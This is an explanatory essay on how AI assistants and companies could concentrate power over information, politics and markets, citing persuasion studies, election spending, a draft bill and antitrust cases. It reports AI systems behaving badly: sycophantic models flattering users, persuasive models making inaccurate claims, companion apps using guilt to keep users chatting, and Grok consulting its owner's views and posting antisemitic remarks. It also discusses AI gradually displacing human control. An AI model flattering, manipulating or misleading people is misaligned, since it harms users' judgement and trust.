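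The loss of visitors to websites could narrow the range of sources that assistants draw on. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes a "paradox of reuse", in which search services depend on websites but stop sending them readers. Agarwal and Sen add that large publishers may be able to negotiate payment for their content while small ones can't. Assistants would then rely more on a few well-known publishers.

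The sources an assistant uses already depend a good deal on who built it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems and recorded the websites each one cited.

| Share of citations | OpenAI model with web search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopaedias and reference works | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
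| News media | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

The first column reflects a choice about which sources are authoritative, of the kind Lazar described during the pandemic, even if many people would call the result an improvement. OpenAI and Google made that choice differently. Google's summaries also sounded more confident. Words such as "perhaps" were 60% rarer in them than in the answers of an OpenAI model working without web search. Some of that difference may be justified, since there is less reason to hedge after looking something up.

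Citations are a weak safeguard against this influence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) compared four systems and found that ChatGPT cited about twice as many sources per answer as Gemini, but its citations were the most concentrated on a few websites. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave a source more often than Gemini 3 Pro did, in 98% of its responses, but was right less often (85% of the time, compared with 94%). Companies can also favour their own sites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that when the Chinese search engine Baidu answered Chinese-language queries with AI overviews, the most visible sources were mainly Baidu's own sites.

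### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The conversations were also 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

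The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to persuade. Giving it personal details about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter.

The same methods made the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg's team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. The falsehoods themselves may not have helped, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.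 The errors seem to be a side effect of making as many claims as possible.

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people, who were paid well and offered bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters could choose the issues, and some came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

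| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing errors, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

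Whether this concentrates power depends on who can get a persuasive model. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing behind a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and extra training made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign group could therefore run a very persuasive system, though it would still lack OpenAI's billion users. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to the best models, the suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

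### Writing that grows more alike

People also use assistants to write, and this affects what they say to one another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas improved individual short stories but made different writers' stories more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes related results. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with an AI model's help were less varied. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to think of ideas produced more similar ideas as a group, though each felt more productive. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content unchanged.

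Each writer in these experiments had a good reason to accept the AI's help, but readers are worse off because they get a hundred decent stories with much the same plot. This makes the problem hard to solve by asking individuals to use AI less.

An AI assistant's writing suggestions can change people's opinions as well as their style. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen. It cites earlier experiments in which a biased assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. In one of these, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. When an assistant suggested next words that favoured one side, both the posts and the writers' later answers shifted towards that side.

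Competition between AI assistants preserves less variety when their habits are similar, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that they often are. The team gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 leading models and used software to score the similarity of their answers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71–82%. Two models from the same Chinese company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river.

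*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes some good objections to the study by Jiang's team. That study compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. When Schaeffer's team looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20–32% still passed the 0.8 threshold that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and simple changes to the request produced more variety. Some of the effect survives, because pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as the pairs expressing different ideas, and 80.5% of answers in the new data still compared time to a river.

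Neither team asked people the questions it asked the models, and many human writers would also have chosen the river. The experiments with human writers are therefore better evidence that AI reduces variety than the comparisons between models.

### Assistants trained to please

Developers train assistants partly by having people compare two answers, then making answers like the preferred one more likely. But people tend to like being agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, meaning one that supported a user's mistaken view, to a correct one.

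As with a feed, much depends on how heavily training weights approval against quality. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and has an 80% chance. If training adds half the chance of approval to the quality score, the honest answer scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. If it adds twice the chance of approval, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.3 to 2.1.

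On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

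*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Participants who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that measured only satisfaction and repeat use would conclude that flattery had improved its product.

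The risk is greatest in products that people use for company. Companionship is a small part of what people use general assistants for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. But some apps sell companionship as their main service. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app replied with a tactic such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people chatting up to 14 times as long as a plain goodbye did.

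Advertising gives companies that make general assistants a similar reason to hold people's attention. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for people who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them affect what ChatGPT says. It also said that it does not optimise for time spent in the product. Anthropic announced in the same month that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. Outsiders can check whether an advertisement is labelled much more easily than whether an advertiser's interests have affected an answer, because a slightly more favourable description of a hotel chain, for example, would not stand out.

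### Orders from the owner

Before each conversation, a developer can give its model a set of instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't normally see. Changing a sentence there takes minutes and affects everyone who uses the product. Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, provided several examples in 2025.

In February, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who acted without approval, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or other unrelated subjects. The company said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it began publishing the instructions.

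In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. The company apologised and traced the problem to instructions that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users on X. xAI presumably didn't intend this result, but it came from the company's control over Grok.

The New York Times reported in September 2025 that when a user asked Grok that July about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a frequent concern of Musk's. The newspaper also asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

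Most of these changes came to light because Grok posts many of its answers in public and some of them were absurd, so Grok is a poor guide to how often owners interfere. A careful owner would seek smaller changes, and could train the preference into the assistant so that users couldn't extract it by asking for its instructions.

### How assistants differ from feeds

An AI assistant usually gives one composed answer, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees posts that contradict each other and at least learns that people disagree. The assistant's users can ask for the other side, but only if they suspect there is one. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew finding that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits, so hardly anyone checked what the summary had left out.

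Outsiders also find it harder to see what assistants tell people. Milli and colleagues could collect the tweets that Twitter showed their volunteers. Researchers can ask an assistant their own questions, but they can't see the millions of private conversations other people have with it. A test from a new account won't show how an assistant answers someone when it can draw on two years of their past conversations. If a company gave its assistant different instructions for users in one country during an election, a researcher elsewhere could miss the change.

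Many assistants now remember earlier conversations. This may not make them much more persuasive, since personal details had only a small effect in the 2025 experiments. Memory may matter more because it makes switching to another assistant harder, as it does with agents that shop for people. It may also strengthen the appeal of an assistant that nearly always agrees, and OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse.

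### Does the influence last?

The persuasive effects in these experiments faded. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. An AI's lead in raising money for charity had also disappeared four and a half months later.

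A shift of 1.9 points is small, and it is an average change on a scale of agreement, so it doesn't mean 1.9% of people would vote differently. But it came from a single conversation of about 14 minutes, and people who use an assistant every day might hear the same slant hundreds of times. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The artificial setting is a stronger reason for caution, because researchers paid people to discuss politics and told the AI to win the argument. Most people don't choose to spend 15 minutes on dense arguments about housing policy, and as far as anyone knows, the makers of ordinary assistants don't instruct them to take sides on it. The results show how much an AI's owner could influence people who were willing to listen.

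Users can also leave. Agarwal and Sen sent some participants to AI Mode, Google's fully conversational search, for all their queries. Many dropped out, and some installed other software to get around it. So people do resist an AI product that gets in their way, but these participants had noticed the problem. Users are unlikely to switch assistants over a source they don't know is missing, and people who used a flattering model wanted to use it again. Switching also does little for variety if the next assistant gives similar answers.

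The most hopeful objection is that assistants may inform people better than feeds do. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. According to the Reuters Institute, the most common way people use chatbots for news is to ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a feed. Answers drawn from an encyclopaedia also seem like an improvement on a ranking system that amplifies angry posts about politics.

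This is probably right for most questions today. The concern about power remains, though, because people have more reason to rely on a source that is usually good. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. An owner who wanted to mislead people on one subject would be more likely to succeed if the assistant had been accurate on all the others.

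### Influence that nobody chose

Much of this influence is unintended. No executive decided that models should compare time to a river, and OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter its users. In July 2025, users noticed that the new version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said that nobody had told it to, and that the model had inferred that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or its owner thought.

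A company that changes culture by accident hasn't yet exercised power over it. The people affected may not care, since their stories are just as alike either way, but the distinction affects how others can respond. An order leaves evidence, such as a line in a system prompt or an employee who remembers typing it, and an investigator can ask who gave it. If the effect is accidental, someone must measure it before anyone can object, and the company has most of the data.

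As with a feed's weights, an accidental effect becomes a choice once the company notices it and leaves it in place. OpenAI reversed the update that made ChatGPT much more agreeable, but only after users had spent a weekend posting ridiculous examples. If the update had made ChatGPT only a little more agreeable, users would have had nothing to post, and the ratings would have gone up.

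## Can companies turn wealth and influence into lasting political power?

A company that changes what people buy or read still has to obey the law, and in a democracy voters can replace the lawmakers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI could weaken this control step by step, even if nobody plans it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. First, people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Second, the systems depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs staff as well as customers who earn enough to buy its products. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers to spread it, which has limited the damage it could do before dying out. This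 dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

AI then does more and more of the work. A firm whose managers approve every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and competing governments face similar pressure. As people's work matters less, their deliberate control weakens too, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

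Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The table uses invented numbers to show how AI could have a similar effect. It counts only direct losses from every $100 of tax revenue.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on wages | $60 | $10 |
| Taxes on five large AI companies | $5 | $70 |
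| Other taxes | $35 | $20 |
| Loss if a tenth of workers strike | $6 | $1 |
| Loss if one of the five companies leaves | $1 | $14 |

The change gives the government much more to fear from the AI company, whereas before, its workers posed a greater threat than any AI company did.

In the last step, changes in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. If this produces friendlier laws and attitudes, they can replace more workers and earn more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence government policy and public opinion of smoking.

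Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to correct another, such as a government to regulate a market, can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on the government, which now needs them less. In the mildest outcome, people are rich but have little say over where society is going. In the worst, they can't secure land, energy or food against competition from AI systems.

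### Do companies gain the power, or do AI systems?

The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that companies and the people who run them gain power over everyone else. The other is that people in general, possibly including chief executives, lose power to AI systems.

Suppose a company's AI recommends closing a factory. If the board can refuse and the company survives, the board still has power, even if the workers have very little. If every company that refuses such advice goes bankrupt, the directors can still vote but have no real choice. Kulveit and colleagues write that debate has often focused on the first situation, but they are mainly concerned about the second.

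Either claim could be true without the other. A few executives could keep control of their AI systems and use them to dominate a country. Or thousands of small firms could each hand their decisions to AI, leaving no company dominant and hardly any person in control. Breaking up large companies would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

### Owners, voters and governments keep formal control

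One objection is that human shareholders can still appoint a board when AI does all the work, and the board can have the systems switched off. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Because the entrepreneurs were also people, the example shows that old owners can lose to new ones, which supports the claim about companies better than the claim about AI systems. Ownership also does not protect the many Americans who own no shares.

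Voting gives people stronger leverage, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work and receive a lot of public money, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. These cases suggest that governments don't automatically ignore people whose work they can do without. Neither case is a perfect test, though. Workers support generous pensions partly because they expect to retire, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

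Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. This is possible, but ministers could still reject the advice, as they sometimes reject advice from civil servants now. The danger would be greater if all the advice came from one or two companies.

Some critics of the industry see disempowerment as a present problem rather than mainly a future one. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that technology companies were already using AI to entrench their power, but that this power was "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". It based this partly on the claim that AI had no profitable uses. Sales have grown since then, which makes that claim look much weaker. The institute's political point doesn't depend on the claim, because people who believe an outcome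 is inevitable have less reason to resist it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms but don't estimate how likely the whole process is or how fast it would happen. Their argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work, and economists such as Albrecht doubt that human labour would lose all its value. But researchers can already check one step in the argument, whether AI companies can turn money into political results.

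### What election money bought in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, led the AI industry's spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

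| Candidate and contest | AI super PAC spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | $15 million for (Public First), $8.1 million against (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for (Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group) | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida's 25th District | $0.26 million for (Leading the Future), $0.86 million for his opponent (Public First) | Won |
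| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana's 1st District | $0.59 million for (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts, Republican, Nebraska Senate | $0.27 million for (Public First) | Won |

Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, so his defeat looks like a success for Leading the Future. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's support as a line of attack, calling Graham "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

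These results suggest that AI money on either side did little to change who won. They don't show that voters chose stricter regulation, because Public First also lost where it spent the most, and most Republicans in close races lost whichever network had backed them. This pattern suggests that the national mood mattered more than AI policy.

Super PACs can make their record look better by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

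White also argues that much of these groups' influence in Congress comes from fear. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which could discourage other politicians from opposing the industry. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won, and that public failure makes the threat less frightening. But a legislator could still quietly drop an AI bill to avoid an expensive campaign, and election results wouldn't show it.

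The sums were also small for this industry. Forecasters expected five technology companies to invest $660 billion in 2026, a rate of $79 million in a little over an hour. They were not the main donors, but the comparison shows how much more the industry could spend. Some political money is also hidden. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counts more than $29 million in direct spending by pro-AI groups and notes that this total excludes "dark money" organisations.

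### When a company drafts the rules

Companies can also try to influence the text of the law. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The main alternative was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both proposals required outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risks, and both would have overridden some state laws on frontier AI.

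The differences between them mostly favoured developers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence or official standards. A developer could then choose the least demanding evaluator. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's. The draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

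The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research.

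Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's policy proposals written as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise the text to make the states' role clearer. He defended the court's role by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He added that the threshold for catastrophic risk came directly from California law.

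Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that some AI accidents could be impossible to undo, so he thinks the government should be able to block a model before arguing about it in court. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Cimino's concern about abuse is still reasonable, because a government that could halt any model immediately could use that threat to punish a company it disliked.

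EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone further than intended. He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) lists the measures he promised to support, including compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself. His promise will be easier to judge when Congress has a bill containing these measures and Anthropic has to decide whether to back it.

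Amodei also described his earlier efforts to shape SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California considered in 2024. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of a letter proposing amendments and called the governor, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill anyway. Anthropic later pushed several other states to pass stricter laws than the one California eventually passed.

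Some people online asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and suspected him of trying to suppress open-weight competitors. Safety advocates had complained that the federal draft was too weak. Both criticisms could be partly true, because a law can be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still require paperwork that a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

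The leak forced Anthropic to promise changes, so the company didn't get everything it wanted. But it had given legislators a text to start from, and it could do so partly because it knew more about the technology than they did. If Congress lacks its own experts, it will keep asking companies for help, even when it distrusts them.

AI companies don't always want the same rules, which limits what any of them can achieve. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the companies are divided over a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Legislators can learn from such disagreements because each company has a reason to point out what is wrong with its rivals' proposals.

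### Resistance from voters and governments

On the night of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Money had less effect on these votes than companies might have hoped. AI companies need buildings and electricity to train and run their models, and local voters can refuse to host the buildings.

However, people who vote against a data centre may be objecting to noise or higher electricity bills rather than to the power of AI companies. A company can also build somewhere else, and if new sites become scarce, existing ones become more valuable. Local resistance could therefore strengthen the companies that already own the most computing capacity, even as it slows the industry.

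Rouhandeh cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Seven in ten opposed data centres in their own communities. This gives politicians a reason to support slower development, but worried voters may still care more about prices or immigration when they choose a candidate. People who oppose AI companies also don't necessarily support taxing the rich. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that California's proposed wealth tax was trailing the day after the election, even though several candidates backed by billionaires had lost.

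The US government has shown that it can hurt a leading developer. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had no comparable way to punish the department. Governments have this power because they control contracts, courts and, as a last resort, force.

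This is evidence that AI companies are not yet beyond the state's reach, but it isn't very reassuring. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot about how AI could concentrate power. A company's refusal was one obstacle to a government that wanted fewer limits on its use of AI. If officials can remove such obstacles by threatening suppliers, power shifts from companies to the government, and ordinary people may be no better off. Hashim thinks the experience also affected Anthropic's draft bill, which he reads as a company's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable administration.

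### Signs that correction is becoming harder

One sign of lasting corporate power would be that elections stop affecting policy. The industry's preferred candidates did badly in 2026, so the new Congress will be a test. If it overrides state AI laws without replacing them with a strong federal standard, the companies will have won through lobbying much of what they failed to win at the polls. One such law wouldn't prove their power was permanent, since a later Congress could repeal it. A series of them, passed despite clear public opposition, would be more worrying.

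Mistakes in a law are much harder to correct when only Congress can change it and states are banned from passing stricter laws than when regulators can update the rules. It would also be a bad sign if regulators came to rely entirely on information from evaluators whom the companies choose and pay.

Dependence on a supplier is easier to measure. A government could ask each agency how long it would take to replace its main AI system and what would stop working in the meantime. In 2026 the Department of War could threaten Anthropic partly because other companies sold capable models. If an agency needed three years to switch, or had nobody left who could do the work without AI, its supplier could refuse to follow an order or a new regulation with much less risk.

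Tax records would show whether governments still depend on their citizens. If the share of revenue from wages fell steadily while the share from a few AI companies rose, that would support the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Automation of armies and law enforcement, which Stead and Hobbs also list, would be another sign that governments depend less on their citizens. In the United States about 60% of GDP still goes to labour, so the situation in the right-hand column of the earlier table is a long way off.

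Other measures would help show whether power was moving to companies or to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, but this is a weak indicator because laws were hard to read long before anyone used AI to write them. It would also help to know how often managers overrule their AI systems, and what happens to firms whose managers do so.

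Perhaps the most practical measure of a company's political power is how long it takes to make the company change after people discover a problem. The states' child safety case against Meta took about three years to settle. AI developers can replace their main models several times in that period, so a court that took as long could rule on a product that nobody uses any more.

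## What can competition law and market rules do?

Most countries have laws against the misuse of market power. These laws let authorities block a merger, sue a company that shuts out its rivals, or set rules for the largest companies in advance. US courts have ruled that Google illegally held monopolies in search and in advertising technology, but both times the judge refused to break up the company. The European Union has acted faster where AI is involved, with an order about chatbots on WhatsApp and new obligations for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

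### Merger review and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger review covers power that a company gains by buying other companies rather than by building its own business. Authorities have to predict how a deal will affect competition, and they can be wrong. But stopping a merger is much easier than undoing one ten years later, when the two companies share staff, software and customers.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open-weight models and data. The price was $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. That implies annual revenue of about $150 million, roughly what Nvidia takes in every three hours.

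Nvidia and Hugging Face mostly sell different things, so the concern is foreclosure. According to Reuters, US Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (summarised in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia could, for example, make Hugging Face's software work best on its own chips and take longer to support chips from AMD or Google. Developers would then find it easiest to run the models they download on Nvidia's hardware.

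In a case like this, authorities usually ask whether the merged company could hurt its rivals and whether it would profit from doing so. Nvidia plausibly could profit. At its gross margin of about 75%, an extra $200 million of chip sales would make up for losing all of Hugging Face's revenue. Those sales would equal 0.04% of Nvidia's annual total, so the risk of losing Hugging Face's revenue would hardly deter it.

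It is less clear that Nvidia could do much harm. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to another website, and Alibaba already runs a similar site, ModelScope. If Hugging Face became noticeably worse for AMD's customers, they could leave. But the site is useful largely because everyone else's models are there, so developers would have to move together. A disadvantage too small to make anyone leave would be harder to resist.

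Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep Hugging Face open across models, software frameworks, clouds and computing platforms. Part of this promise is easy to believe, because every company that runs an open-weight model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Nvidia has much less reason to help those companies use another company's chips. AMD can't enforce the promise unless an authority makes it a binding condition of the deal. Even then, Hugging Face could meet the condition but delay support for AMD's chips, for example by three months.

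In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's competitors, and promised to keep licensing the designs to everyone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia gave it up two months later.

The Justice Department had not sued over Nvidia's Hugging Face deal when Reuters reported the department's questions about it in late October. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The department declined to comment on the case but said it would continue to prioritise advancing "Super Intelligence", the White House's name for AI. That doesn't suggest much willingness to challenge the leading American chip company, although the department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years.

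### How a $13 billion deal can be too small for the EU

The EU's merger thresholds depend on the companies' sales, not on the price of the deal. Under the main test, the European Commission reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million. An alternative test lowers this to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is too low for the main test, and it could meet the alternative one only if most of its sales were in the EU. US law relies mainly on the value of the deal, and in 2025 companies generally had to report deals above $126.4 million.

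A sales test makes sense for a chain of bakeries, whose sales are a fair guide to its importance, but it works badly for a young technology company that gives most of its product away.

National authorities can partly close this gap. Germany and Austria can review some deals because of their price, and Italy and several other countries can choose to review smaller deals that worry them. These countries can then refer a case to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and the Commission approved the purchase. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the merger itself. The deal could therefore escape EU review because Hugging Face's revenue is small, but this isn't guaranteed.

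A company can also acquire another company's technology and staff without buying the company itself. Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and hired Groq's top executives. According to Stan, the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. If authorities look only at changes in share ownership, they will miss deals that transfer only staff and technology.

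### The Google cases: monopoly without a break-up

A company can legally dominate a market, but it breaks the law if it uses that position to keep rivals out. Lawyers call this abuse of dominance in Europe and monopolisation in the United States. A case can end in a fine, orders about how the company must behave, or a break-up, which forces it to sell part of its business.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine, including about $26 billion in 2021. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini assistant, but allowed Google to keep paying for default positions. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data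 on how people use its search engine.

Compulsory data sharing targets the feedback loop between users and data that helped search engines grow. Sharing could help AI companies too, because an assistant needs a good search index to answer questions about recent events. It would help less with training models for programming or mathematics. But search records can reveal private matters even without names attached, and a rival that can use Google's index has less reason to build its own.

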